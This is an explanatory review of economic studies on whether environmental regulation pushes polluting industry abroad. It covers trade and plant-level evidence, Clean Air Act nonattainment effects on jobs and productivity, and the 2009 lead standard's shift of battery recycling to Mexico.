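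Jaffe and colleagues were cautious about their conclusion. They called spending data "notoriously unreliable" even in the United States, and thought other countries' data were worse. They expected the problem to grow as firms redesigned their processes instead of adding filters. They also noted that researchers can hardly measure how strictly governments enforce their rules.

One study in their review, by the economist Joseph Kalt, did find an effect. Kalt compared changes in net exports between 1967 and 1977 with changes in compliance costs. Within manufacturing, industries whose costs rose more did significantly worse in trade. But the relationship was not significant across all 78 industries, and it grew stronger when he dropped the chemical industry. Jaffe and colleagues found the second result troubling because chemical makers have some of the highest abatement costs.

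### The same question across countries

Studies of Mexico compare many industries in one pair of countries. Researchers can also compare many countries to test whether those with strict rules export fewer dirty goods. Tobey described such a test, which he first published in 1990, in *Effects of Domestic Environmental Policy on Patterns of International Trade* (1993).

Tobey selected goods whose US producers spent at least 1.85% of total costs on abatement, including the abatement costs of their suppliers. This gave him five groups: mining, paper, chemicals, steel and other metals. Standard trade theory holds that a country exports goods that make heavy use of whatever it has in abundance, so he explained each country's net exports in 1975 by its stocks of 11 resources:

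net exports = c + b₁ × (capital) + b₂ × (professional workers) + … + b₁₁ × (oil) + d × (strictness)

The strictness score ran from 1 to 7 and came from a 1976 United Nations survey of governments. If strict rules drive dirty industry away, d should be negative. Tobey found no significant effect in any of the five groups, and the estimate of d was positive for three of them.

Tobey, however, had strictness scores for only 23 countries and was estimating 13 coefficients from them, so only a very large effect would have stood out. To get around this, he made a simpler comparison of 58 countries, divided into those with and without enforced rules, and again found no effect. Strict countries also did not lose net exports of dirty goods between 1970 and 1984, when most of them introduced their rules. He attributed these results to abatement costs of only 1% to 2.5% of total costs in most polluting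 industries. He also conceded that his model was probably not precise enough to detect the effect of costs so small, so his results rule out a large shift of dirty industry but not a modest one.

Another weakness is the strictness score, which was based on governments' descriptions of their own policies and gave Singapore a 6 and the United Kingdom a 4. van Beers and van den Bergh (2000), in *The Impact of Environmental Policy on Foreign Trade*, used the same score to study trade between pairs of countries, because opposite effects on trade with different partners can cancel out in a country's total. They too found no significant effect on exports of dirty goods. But countries with strict rules had significantly higher exports overall, although a cost would be expected to reduce exports. They suspected that the score was inaccurate, that the model lacked an important variable, or that strict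 governments were also subsidizing exports.

More recent data show a similar pattern for trade as a whole. *Do Environmental Policies affect Global Value Chains?* (2016), an OECD paper on rich and large emerging economies in the 1990s and 2000s, found that environmental policy was not a major driver of trade but somewhat affected which goods countries specialized in.

### Whether costs are measured correctly

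The small-cost argument depends on the survey figures being roughly right, but it would hold even if they were considerably too low. At the upper end of Morgenstern and colleagues' estimated range, each reported dollar of abatement cost corresponds to $1.64 of total cost. This would raise the 2005 average from 0.44% to 0.72% of shipments, and a 4.5% difference in wages would still match it. Hidden costs would have to be several times larger than reported costs to overturn the argument for manufacturing as a whole.

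Measurement errors are a bigger problem for the statistical tests. Random errors in reported abatement costs push the estimated effect toward zero, and survivor bias can reverse its sign. If an industry's dirtiest plants have already moved to Mexico, the industry will have high imports and low abatement spending among the plants that remain, so low costs will appear to cause imports. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, corrected for problems of this kind and found that rising abatement costs increased US net imports from Mexico and Canada.

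Tobey warned that the first cuts in pollution are usually cheap and later ones increasingly expensive. In Baltimore, for example, the cost of removing airborne particles rose slowly at first and then steeply. A low cost share under one standard therefore does not reliably predict the cost of meeting a tighter one, although new technology may bring the cost down again.

### Whether costs are similar across firms

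An industry's average cost share can be small while some of its firms face a large cost. Furniture makers nationally spent only 0.34% of shipments on abatement in 1991, about half the average for manufacturing, so their industry would be classed as clean in a study that compares industries. The cost of staying was far higher for a Los Angeles plant that could not get a good finish from the new coatings. When such a plant moves to Mexico, imports rise in an industry with low average abatement costs, so the move appears in the study as evidence against a relocation effect.

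Firms facing the same rules also behave differently. Gallagher describes two American-backed power plants under construction in Mexico in 2002, both meant to supply the US market. One company planned to meet California's strict standards, while the other did not intend to meet US standards at all. Averages also conceal this kind of difference, so they don't rule out a few firms moving because of a rule that most of their competitors barely notice.

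### Whether other differences cancel

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises alone. A firm's choice between two places depends on the sum of the cost differences between them. If the large differences offset each other, a small one can determine which place the firm chooses.

The wage gap between the United States and Mexico shows how large a saving other costs can offset. A second 1991 GAO report put the average pay of production workers in 1989, including benefits, at $14.31 an hour in the United States and $1.39 in Mexico. If workers in both countries were equally productive, moving to Mexico would have saved the average manufacturer about 14% of the value of its shipments, more than thirty times its pollution abatement costs. Nearly every factory would have left if nothing had offset that saving, but most stayed. Lower productivity, distance from customers and suppliers,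 and poorer roads and power supply must have offset most of the saving for most firms.

How much industry moves therefore depends on how many firms are close to indifferent between the United States and Mexico. Suppose that, before counting abatement costs, the advantage of staying in the United States is spread evenly across plants from zero to 10% of shipments. If moving is free and saves abatement costs equal to 0.5% of shipments, 5% of the plants will move. If the advantage ranges only from zero to 2%, 25% will move for the same saving. Small costs move little industry when firms' other reasons for staying vary widely in strength, but they can move a lot when most firms have only weak reasons to stay.

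US states are closer to the second case because they share a currency, a federal legal system and a market without tariffs. The economist Timothy Bartik, whose work Jaffe and colleagues reviewed, found that raising a state's corporate tax rate by a tenth, for instance from 5% to 5.5%, reduced the number of new plants by 2% to 3%. For a firm with a profit margin of 8%, that tax increase costs 0.04% of revenue, less than a tenth of the average abatement cost.

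Bartik also added measures of states' environmental rules and found that they had only small and insignificant effects on where firms built plants, although he could not rule out a large effect for the most polluting industries. This might seem surprising if firms respond to a tax difference that small. One likely reason is that Congress set national standards for new plants in 1970, partly to stop states from competing through lax rules, so a firm could not avoid most of its pollution-control costs by choosing a different state.

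## Later trade studies that found an effect

A small abatement cost should make an industry slightly less competitive in trade. But in several early studies, industries with high abatement costs seemed to export more, or to lose less work to Mexico, than industries with low costs. Most of these studies compared industries or countries at a single date, so lasting differences between those industries or countries could distort the results. By the late 1990s economists had many years of PACE data and could follow the same industry as its abatement costs rose.

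### Trade with rich and poor countries

Ederington and colleagues followed 382 US industries from 1978 to 1992, leaving out two years with missing data. Their model was:

net imports / shipments = b₁ × (abatement cost / materials cost) + b₂ × (tariff rate) + b₃ × (human capital share) + b₄ × (physical capital share) + (industry) + (year)

Net imports are imports minus exports. The industry term is a fixed effect, and the year term removes changes common to all industries. Abatement costs averaged 1.1% of materials costs, or about 0.6% of shipments if materials made up 54% of shipments, as they did in 2005.

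Their first estimate matched the earlier result. A 1% rise in an industry's abatement cost was associated with a rise of only 0.04% in its net imports, which was not significantly different from zero.

They then considered why a real effect might be hidden. One possibility was that the United States traded mostly with other rich countries, which had similar rules and were likely to match any new American ones. To test this, they estimated the model separately for different groups of trading partners. The table shows how much net imports changed, in percentage points of shipments, when abatement cost rose by one percentage point of materials cost.

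| Trading partners | Change in net imports | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| OECD members | −0.22 | 0.15 |
| Non-members | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Countries with high environmental standards | −0.23 | 0.15 |
| Countries with low environmental standards | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Only the estimate for countries outside the OECD is statistically significant. It implies that a 1% rise in abatement cost increases net imports from those countries by about 0.2%, five times the figure for all trade. Sorting countries by a ranking of their environmental standards gives the same signs, but the estimate for low-standard countries is less than half as large and is not statistically significant. This is a problem for the finding, because the ranking measures the strictness of standards more directly than OECD membership does. However, the ranking covers fewer countries, because 43 had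 no score.

The significant effect is still small in absolute terms. If the average industry's abatement cost had doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2% of materials cost, its net imports from non-OECD countries would have risen by about 0.28% of shipments.

### Industries that are hard to move

Another possibility was that the industries with the highest abatement costs could not easily leave. Ederington and colleagues measured three obstacles to moving. The first was the cost of freight, adjusted for distance. The second was plant costs, their term for the value of an industry's buildings and other structures relative to its shipments. The third was how tightly an industry's factories clustered within the United States, a sign that firms gain from being near one another. They then estimated how the effect of abatement costs varied with each obstacle.

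Plant costs mattered most. When they used this measure alone, the result was:

effect of abatement cost = 2.12 − 5.47 × (structures / shipments)

One more point of abatement cost raises net imports by 0.82 points in an industry with average plant costs, where the ratio is 0.237. The predicted effect is zero at a ratio of 0.39. When the model includes all three obstacles, the same increase raises net imports by 1.5 points in a footloose industry (one in the lowest fifth on every obstacle), 0.96 points in a typical industry and 0.2 points in one that is hard to move. Of the three obstacles, only plant costs remain statistically significant.

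Cement, flat glass and pulp mills had some of the highest plant costs, while book publishers and bicycle makers had some of the lowest. Cement was also among the most expensive goods to ship. Industries like cement pollute heavily because they use heat or chemicals to process large amounts of raw material, which also takes a large plant built for the purpose. Their products are often heavy for their price, which makes them expensive to ship.

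To check whether this link was hiding an effect, Ederington and colleagues tested whether an extra point of abatement cost mattered more in industries that already spent a lot on abatement. It seemed to matter less, but once they accounted for the three obstacles, the difference shrank by almost nine tenths and was no longer significant. Dirty industries had responded less mainly because they were harder to move. An average over all industries therefore includes both mobile industries with little reason to leave and industries that have a strong reason to leave but cannot.

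### How a cost share can fall when rules get stricter

Levinson and Taylor thought survivor bias was distorting the abatement figures. The PACE survey reports costs for broad sectors, which contain narrower industries, some much dirtier than others. If a sector has four industries of equal size that spend 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% of value added on abatement, the sector as a whole spends 4%.

1. The government tightens its rules, and each industry's cost rises by half, to 1.5%, 3%, 4.5% and 15%. If all four continued to produce, the sector would now spend 6%.
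2. The dirtiest industry can no longer compete with foreign producers. It closes, and its customers buy imports.
3. The next survey covers the three industries that are left, which spend an average of 3%.

The rules became stricter and imports rose, but the recorded cost share fell from 4% to 3%. In a comparison of many sectors, the ones that lose the most dirty production will show the smallest increases in recorded cost and the largest increases in imports. This biases the estimated effect toward zero or makes it negative.

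Levinson and Taylor built a model in which this happens. They represented environmental rules as a tax on pollution and ranked the industries within a sector by α, the share of revenue that goes to the tax. An industry produces at home if its costs are lower there, which is true when:

(home cost of labor and capital) / (foreign cost) < (foreign pollution tax / home pollution tax)^(α/(1 − α))

If labor and capital cost 10% less at home than abroad, and the pollution tax is twice as high, the home country makes everything with an α below about 13% and imports the rest. If it raises its tax to three times the foreign level, the cutoff drops to about 9%, and industries with an α between about 9% and 13% move abroad.

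The cutoff can also move when home rules stay the same. If foreign labor becomes cheaper, the home country loses its dirtiest industries, so imports rise and the recorded cost share falls. If foreign governments tighten their own rules, some dirty production returns, so imports fall and the recorded share rises. Either change makes higher abatement costs appear to reduce imports, and researchers seldom have the data to correct for it.

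Levinson and Taylor tested whether the mix of US industry had changed in this way by recalculating abatement costs for 1974 to 1994 as if each industry had kept its 1974 share of manufacturing. The actual cost share rose quickly in the late 1970s and then leveled off. The recalculated share was higher, and it was higher still when they divided manufacturing more finely. US manufacturing had therefore shifted toward cleaner industries, although they could not tell how much of the shift was due to regulation.

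They also admitted that the bias could be in the opposite direction. If a very dirty industry is tied to a mine or forest while cleaner assembly plants are free to leave, their departure will raise the recorded cost share. This is a serious possibility because the results on plant costs suggest that the dirtiest industries are often the last to leave.

### Estimates for Mexico and Canada

Levinson and Taylor studied US trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 sectors from 1977 to 1986. The average sector spent 1.22% of value added on pollution abatement, and this share roughly doubled over the period.

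At a single point in time, the 20 sectors with the lowest abatement costs had higher net imports from Mexico than the 20 with the highest, while the reverse was true for Canada. Oddly, the United States seemed to be buying clean goods from the country with lax rules and dirty goods from the one with strict rules. This was probably because Canada is rich in natural resources, which are dirty to process, and Mexico had cheap labor for assembly. Over time, however, the sectors whose abatement costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from both countries, though the difference was significant only for Canada.

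Fixed effects control for lasting advantages such as Canada's forests, but they don't correct survivor bias. To address that, Levinson and Taylor used an instrument based on where industries are located. States set much of American pollution policy, and different sectors are concentrated in different states. If chemical plants expand in a state with many furniture makers, the state may tighten its rules for everyone, and furniture makers will pay more to comply for reasons unrelated to their own industry.

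For each sector, they calculated the average income per person and the average emissions of 14 pollutants by other sectors in the states where it operated. They weighted each state by its share of the sector's value added in 1977, so later moves by the sector could not affect these averages. They left out the states that border Mexico when studying trade with Mexico, and did the same for Canada.

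The table gives their main results, with dollar amounts at 1982 prices. The percentages are the change in net imports as a share of total imports, because a percentage change in net imports means little when imports and exports are nearly equal.

| Result | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in net imports when abatement cost rises 1%, fixed effects | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Same, with instruments | 0.4% | 0.6% |
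| Net imports due to higher abatement costs, average sector, fixed effects | $6 million | $53 million |
| Same, with instruments | $14 million | $79 million |
| Growth in imports plus exports, average sector | $154 million | $601 million |

In the instrumental-variable estimates, rising abatement costs account for an increase in net imports equal to 9% of the growth in trade with Mexico and 13% of the growth in trade with Canada. Levinson and Taylor summarize this as about 10%. For the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, the same calculation gives 57% for Mexico and 76% for Canada, but they warn that an estimate based on average sectors may not hold for such extreme ones.

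The instruments have weaknesses. Valid instruments should all give about the same answer, but a standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that these did. The set used for Mexico also predicted abatement costs rather weakly. Some instruments were related to abatement costs in the opposite direction from the one the theory suggests. Richer residents should want stricter rules, but abatement costs grew more slowly in sectors located where incomes were rising fastest. Levinson and Taylor suggested that this might have happened because national rules forced lax states to catch up.

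They tried seven other versions of the analysis. The effect of one point of abatement cost on net imports ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 points for Mexico and from 0.57 to 1.73 points for Canada. All are larger than the fixed-effects estimates of 0.064 for Mexico and 0.53 for Canada. There is good evidence that higher abatement costs increased imports, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of three or more.

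### Small costs or poor methods

Jaffe and colleagues had given small costs as one reason why early studies found so little effect. Levinson and Taylor disagreed and blamed the studies' methods. They argued that small costs might explain a small effect, but not the absence of any effect, let alone one with the wrong sign. Ederington and colleagues also rejected this explanation, because trade was no more sensitive to an extra point of abatement cost in industries where such costs were high.

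That test shows only that a percentage point of abatement cost has no larger effect on trade in a dirty industry than in a clean one. Even if each point has the same effect, an industry that spends 1% on abatement has less trade at stake than one that spends 10%.

The results for Mexico and Canada partly support both sides. The average sector shipped $15.6 billion of goods a year, and its abatement costs rose by 0.64% of value added. If value added was about 44% of shipments, this increase was about $44 million a year. The instrumental-variable estimates imply that net imports from the two countries rose by $93 million as a result, or about $2 for each extra dollar of abatement cost. That is a strong response, but $93 million was only 0.6% of what the sector shipped, because the increase in cost was small. Even in the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, the rise in net imports was about 2.5%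 of shipments.

Early researchers therefore often failed to find an effect because their methods were poor. Later studies found one, but it is modest because compliance costs are small. The totals would be higher if they included imports from countries other than Mexico and Canada, though those two were among the easiest places for American production to go.

### Newer estimates

In *Globalization and the Environment*, Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021) reviewed the research and concluded that recent studies support a pollution haven effect, but that its size varies widely and some studies find none. One of the largest estimates in their review comes from Jevan Cherniwchan and Nouri Najjar, who found that stricter air quality standards in Canada reduced the average affected exporter's export revenue by about 20%. They used firm-level data, as does much of the research on the US Clean Air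 Act.

*Sources of Comparative Advantage in Polluting Industries* (Broner, Bustos and Carvalho, 2012) also found a large effect, with lax rules giving a country an advantage in polluting industries comparable in size to the advantage from its stock of capital. The paper used weather as an instrument for regulation, because a government has less reason to restrict pollution where the air disperses it quickly, and the weather is unlikely to affect trade in factory goods in many other ways.

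Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, found a smaller effect in trade among 31 countries from 1990 to 2006. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the barriers between them. He controlled for everything about each exporter and importer in a given year, and for every lasting feature of each pair of countries, such as distance. He could then estimate the effect of changes in how strict one country's rules were relative to the other's, which he measured with an OECD index.

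Karlsson found no effect for manufacturing as a whole, but in the five dirtiest sectors a 10% increase in the exporter's relative strictness reduced exports by 1.1%. That effect was no longer significant when he included each country's sales to itself without allowing for the general growth of international trade. The comparable estimate in *Do Environmental Policies affect Global Value Chains?* is about half as large as Karlsson's, and that paper found the effects to be notably smaller than those of removing trade barriers.

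He then tested nine dirty sectors separately. After he corrected for the number of tests, only iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals showed a clear effect, of 1.2% to 1.6% for each 10% increase in strictness. Earlier researchers had classed all three as footloose because they depend less on local raw materials. But Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, describe steel as tied to its location by expensive plants and infrastructure. This disagreement makes it hard to predict which industry will move next from how footloose it is.

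Karlsson also suggested that the early studies may have been right about their own time. Most used data from before 1990, when trade was less open, and firms may have had fewer opportunities to escape strict rules. This could be part of the explanation, but it does not fit the estimates for Mexico and Canada, which use only data from 1977 to 1986.

Data on where companies open foreign operations also point to some relocation. Candau and Dienesch (2017), in *Pollution Haven and Corruption Paradise*, studied the affiliates of European firms in 148 countries from 2007 to 2009 and found that polluting affiliates were more common where environmental standards were lax. They estimated that relocation would fall by 6% if all European countries had the same standards. *Exporting Pollution*, a study of multinational firms' carbon dioxide emissions, found that firms based in countries with strict environmental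 policies pollute in countries with weaker ones, mostly in response to tighter rules at home.

### Whether dirty industry ends up where rules are weak

All these estimates measure what happens when one country's rules become stricter and everything else stays the same. They do not show that polluting industries move from strict countries to lax ones when trade barriers fall, a stronger claim that Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, called the pollution haven hypothesis. The hypothesis can be true only if the pollution haven effect is strong, but the effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false. For example, a rich country with plenty of capital may export steel despite strict rules, but less than it would under lax ones.

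Copeland and colleagues found little evidence for the hypothesis. They describe a calculation by Arik Levinson, who coauthored both of the main studies above. Between 1987 and 2001, US manufacturing output grew by 24% while its air pollution fell by about 25%, a gap of 49 points. Levinson attributed 13 of those points to a shift toward cleaner industries, and only about 4 of the 13 to imports. Most of the other 36 points came from lower pollution within each industry.

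In *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?*, Levinson (2023) found that the mix of goods rich countries import has shifted toward cleaner industries. But poor countries emit more to make the same goods, so growing trade has still added to their pollution. In *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Brunel and Levinson (2021) found no sign that lax American climate policy had attracted polluting industry from abroad.

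Dirty industry can also concentrate in countries with weak environmental rules for reasons unrelated to those rules. Shapiro (2025), in *Institutions, Comparative Advantage, and the Environment*, found that industries that depend on good courts, banks and labor market institutions tend to be clean. Countries with strong institutions therefore specialize in clean goods, even after accounting for environmental rules and supplies of labor and capital. Since countries with weak institutions often have weak environmental rules too, someone who simply compares countries could mistake the effect of institutions for an effect of environmental rules.

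The hypothesis ought to hold for South Asia's trade with OECD countries, because the gap in environmental rules is large and lasting. Some of the region's dirty exports did grow, but Saleem and Gozgor tested the relationship industry by industry and found only weak evidence that regulation was the cause. They thought changes in demand and in the region's own industries mattered at least as much.

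Estimates from past rules may not apply to much larger costs, though. *Why we can't confirm the pollution haven hypothesis* (Feddersen 2012) models an industry whose firms benefit from being close together. No firm wants to be the only one to leave, so a small difference in pollution taxes causes no relocation. A large enough difference can make the whole cluster move at once, and restoring the old tax may not bring it back. A researcher who studied only small cost differences in such an industry would find no relocation and could not tell how large a difference would trigger it.

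## Clean Air Act counties and the recycling of car batteries

Trade figures cover whole industries, so they reveal little about how individual plants respond to stricter rules. Economists can observe this in the United States because the Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on polluting plants in some counties than in others. After Congress amended the law in 1970, EPA set national limits on carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide, ozone and airborne particles in outdoor air. A county is in "attainment" for a pollutant if its air meets the limit and in "nonattainment" if it doesn't. In nonattainment counties, the state must impose stricter rules on the plants that contribute to that pollutant.

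### Two sets of rules in one country

The table summarizes the rules after a second round of amendments in 1977, as described by Becker and Henderson (1997) in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*.

| Polluting plant | Nonattainment county | Attainment county |
|---|---|---|
| New, large | Cleanest equipment in existence, whatever it costs | Best available equipment, negotiated with cost in mind |
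| New, small | Same as for large plants, but with weaker enforcement | No equipment rules |
| Existing | "Reasonably available" controls, usually added to old equipment | No equipment rules unless a large plant expands |

In nonattainment counties, the state can also require a new plant to pay for emission cuts at an existing one. None of these rules apply to plants in clean industries in either kind of county.

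Simply comparing polluting plants in the two kinds of county would be misleading, because counties with dirty air have often long been profitable places for industry. Researchers therefore also compare each plant with itself, before and after its county changes status, and with clean plants in the same county. For example, the recession of 1980 to 1982 cut production at all sorts of factories in Pittsburgh, which was in nonattainment for all four pollutants. The decline at clean plants there shows how much of the decline at polluting plants was due to the recession.

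A county's status also depends partly on the weather. Wind carries ozone from the Ohio Valley to the Northeast, where almost every county was in nonattainment at some point, including some with little ozone-producing industry.

### Jobs, capital and output

Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, applied these comparisons to 1.75 million plant records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. He counted an industry as a polluter if it produced at least 7% of industrial emissions of a pollutant. Leaving out some minor controls, his model was:

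growth over five years = (plant) + (industry in that period) + (county in that period) + b × (plant emits a pollutant for which its county is in nonattainment)

The plant term is a fixed effect, and the next two terms remove shocks that hit a whole industry or a whole county. Greenstone estimated a separate b for each pollutant, multiplied each b by the jobs, capital or output of the affected plants, and added up the results for 1972 to 1987. An asterisk marks statistically significant estimates.

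| Effect of nonattainment | Jobs | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | −16.3%* | −9.2% | −14.6%* |
| Ozone | −4.9%* | −4.1% | −3.2% |
| Sulfur dioxide | +0.1% | −6.3% | −1.0% |
| Particles | −2.4% | −4.3% | −3.2% |
| Total loss | 590,000 | $37 billion | $75 billion |
| 95% range for the loss | 118,000 to 1,065,000 | −$16 billion to $90 billion | −$27 billion to $178 billion |
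| Loss as a share of all manufacturing | 3.4% | 6.5% | 3.7% |

The ranges are probably too wide. Greenstone added up the ends of the four pollutants' ranges, as if the errors in all four estimates ran in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range for jobs would be about 306,000 to 877,000.

The choice of model affects the total more. Ozone accounts for 423,000 of the 590,000 lost jobs, because almost a third of manufacturing workers were in industries that contribute to ozone. Greenstone's estimate for ozone is −4.9% with plant fixed effects but only −1.1%, and not statistically significant, without them. Applying his estimates without plant fixed effects to the same employment figures gives a total of about 197,000 jobs, and his simpler models give even lower totals. He preferred the version with plant fixed effects, although adding them did not significantly improve the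 model's fit. There is good evidence that the rules slowed the growth of some polluting plants, especially those emitting carbon monoxide, but 590,000 is the highest total from his main models.

### Moved or lost

These totals are gaps between two groups of counties, so they don't show how much industry the country lost. Suppose two counties have 100 factory jobs each, and a rule in one drives 10 jobs to the other. The counties now have 90 and 110 jobs, a gap of 20, but only 10 jobs moved and the country lost none. If all the lost activity had moved to attainment counties, Greenstone's 590,000 would correspond to 295,000 jobs that moved and no national loss.

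Greenstone doubted that all of the activity lost in nonattainment counties had moved elsewhere in the country. Steel and paper mills are expensive to relocate, and a firm could not count on a county staying in attainment. Of the 945 counties that were in nonattainment for at least one pollutant, only 21 kept the same status for all four pollutants throughout. His totals also leave out any effect of the milder rules in attainment counties, so they may understate the law's total cost to the country.

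New plants responded strongly, as expected, since they have no old site to abandon. Becker and Henderson used plant data for 1963 to 1992 in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000) and found that nonattainment reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Earlier researchers, including Bartik, had found little response when they compared whole states. But a firm did not have to leave its state to avoid the strictest rules. In many regions it could build in a cleaner county with similar wages and the same customers, so even a modest saving could decide the location.

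The effect was largest in industries with big plants, which regulators watched most closely. In interviews for their 1997 paper, Becker and Henderson learned that officials in Rhode Island inspected large plants every year but visited small ones once or twice a decade, if ever. Agreeing on the equipment for a major plant could take two years of almost weekly meetings. As a result, production shifted toward smaller firms. Large plants built before the rules also had an advantage, because regulators let them keep much of their old equipment while new competitors had to buy the cleanest available.

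Some production did go abroad. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and used differences in how heavily the Clean Air Act regulated them. She found that regulation led firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Because the 9% is measured against foreign output, it equals only 1.8% of total output for a firm that makes a fifth of its goods abroad. Output in the United States did not necessarily fall by the same amount, since a firm can expand abroad without closing anything at home.

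Heavily regulated firms did not favor developing countries when they expanded, which is surprising if they were looking for weak rules. This also differs from the trade estimates, in which rising abatement costs increased imports only from countries outside the OECD. Multinationals may have preferred countries where they already had plants and customers.

### Productivity and profit

A plant can keep all its workers and still become more expensive to run. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, measured this cost with nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993. They calculated each plant's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given quantity of inputs:

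log(productivity) = log(output) − (weighted sum of the logs of labor, capital, materials and energy)

The weights are each input's share of industry costs. A scrubber counts as capital and an environmental compliance officer as labor, but neither makes anything the plant can sell, so both reduce productivity. Staff time and lost flexibility reduce it too, even if managers don't report them as abatement costs.

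Among polluting plants that stayed open, nonattainment reduced productivity by 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Greenstone and colleagues' other estimates of the loss ranged from 1.6%, when they left out plants that had changed industry, to 4.4%, with the most detailed controls. At the central estimate, the affected plants lost $11.0 billion of output a year in 2010 dollars.

They gave three main reasons why 2.6% is too low. First, the Clean Air Act probably also regulated some of the plants they counted as clean, so the gap between clean and polluting plants understates the true loss. They could not correct for this, but they estimated corrections for the other two problems. Second, the census records a plant's revenue, not its physical output. If a plant makes 4% less from the same inputs but raises its price by 1.4%, its revenue falls by only 2.6%. In data on 459 industries,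 prices rose by about 0.35% when productivity fell by 1%, which implies that the true loss was 4.0%.

For ready-mixed concrete, the census records both price and quantity. Concrete plants in nonattainment counties charged 2.7% more and produced 3.3% less from the same inputs, although the output estimate was not quite statistically significant. Their revenue productivity barely changed. Concrete is too heavy to ship far, so these plants face little competition from outside their area and could pass most of the cost on to customers.

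The third reason is survivor bias. Nonattainment raised the yearly closure rate of polluting plants by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 3.7%. Nobody could observe how much productivity the closed plants had lost, so Greenstone and colleagues assumed that each had done worse than the median plant. If 6% of plants close, they reasoned, the median of the original group is the 44th percentile of the survivors. This adjustment raised the estimated productivity loss by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, to 4.8%.

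That correction looks too large. If the lowest-ranked 6 of 100 plants close, the plant originally ranked 50th from the bottom is now 44th of 94, which is about the 47th percentile. Using the 44th percentile instead nearly doubles the correction. The correction also includes closures of regulated plants that would have happened without the rules. But when Greenstone and colleagues tried a different method, based on averages and stronger assumptions, they got a correction about three times as large as their preferred one. Halving the preferred correction would reduce the total loss only from 4.8% to about 4.4%, so the adjustment for prices matters more.

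A loss of 4.8% comes to about $21 billion a year. The table shows this cost and the uncorrected $11 billion as shares of three bases. The figures for all manufacturing shipments are approximate because they use Greenstone's average for a slightly shorter period.

| Base | Surviving plants, uncorrected | Corrected for prices and closures |
|---|---|---|
| Output of polluting plants in nonattainment counties | 2.6% | 4.8% |
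| Shipments of all manufacturers | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Pre-tax profits of all manufacturers | 4.7% | 8.8% |

The $21 billion cost is a trivial share of manufacturing shipments but 8.8% of manufacturing profits. Customers paid part of it through higher prices, so profits fell by less, closer to 6%.

Even this understates the effect on regulated plants, because the base includes the profits of clean industries and of plants in attainment counties. Suppose a regulated plant has revenue of 100 and costs of 92. If it produces 4.8% less from the same inputs and cannot raise its price, its profit falls by 60%, from 8 to 3.2. If it raises its price by as much as the estimates imply, its profit still falls by about 40%.

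The corrected cost is about the same share of shipments as all the abatement operating costs that manufacturers reported in 1991, even though it covers only the effect of stricter air rules in nonattainment counties and the reported costs also cover water pollution and waste. This is partly because the productivity measure charges plants for the money tied up in equipment, which the reported costs leave out. But the comparison also suggests that hidden costs were larger than Morgenstern and colleagues found when they tested reported spending.

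### How unevenly the cost fell

Makers of organic chemicals accounted for most of the $11 billion. They lost about 17% of their productivity in nonattainment counties, or $9.2 billion of output a year. Producers of nonferrous metals lost 6.3%, and makers of rubber and plastic products lost 2.4%. Pulp and paper mills became 2.5% more productive, and the remaining industries showed no significant change. Refineries seemed to gain from the carbon monoxide rules, but losses from the sulfur dioxide rules offset those gains.

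The industries that lost the most productivity were not always the ones that lost jobs. In Greenstone's earlier study, pulp and paper mills in counties that failed all four standards lost almost 29% of their jobs over five years, while organic chemical plants showed no job losses, though that estimate was very imprecise. Both sets of results can be right, because a chemical plant that needs more workers per ton of product loses productivity without losing jobs, and a paper company can raise its average productivity by shrinking its worst mills.

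### Car batteries

An air quality standard for lead provides a clearer case because it affected very few plants. In January 2009 EPA cut the limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found ten American plants where average lead levels nearby were above the new limit in 2007. Eight of them recycled lead from used batteries, mostly car batteries. Recycled batteries supplied about 90% of the refined lead produced in the United States, but the recycling industry had only 15 plants.

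Tanaka and colleagues traced the effects of the new limit from the air around these plants to the health of babies in Mexico. They started with readings from air monitors within two miles of American plants that emit lead. Lead fell by 44% where it had been above the new limit, compared with places where it had already been below.

American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test for a break in the series, which did not use the date of the rule change, placed the break between May and August 2009. A separate EPA rule on lead smelters may have contributed to the later growth, but it was issued in 2012, too late to explain the start of the increase.

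Mexican recyclers expanded to handle the batteries. The table compares the growth of their value added with the average for other industries in the primary metals sector.

| Growth in value added | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican battery recyclers | 62% | 243% |
| Similar Mexican industries | 78% | −2% |

US output of recycled lead fell by only 13% from 2007 to 2014, even as the smaller Mexican industry more than tripled in value added. Five of the 15 US plants closed, although a new one opened in South Carolina.

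To measure the effect on health, Tanaka and colleagues compared births to mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with births to those living two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. In Health Ministry hospitals, which mostly serve poorer families outside the social security system, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%. The study found no significant effect in private or other public hospitals.

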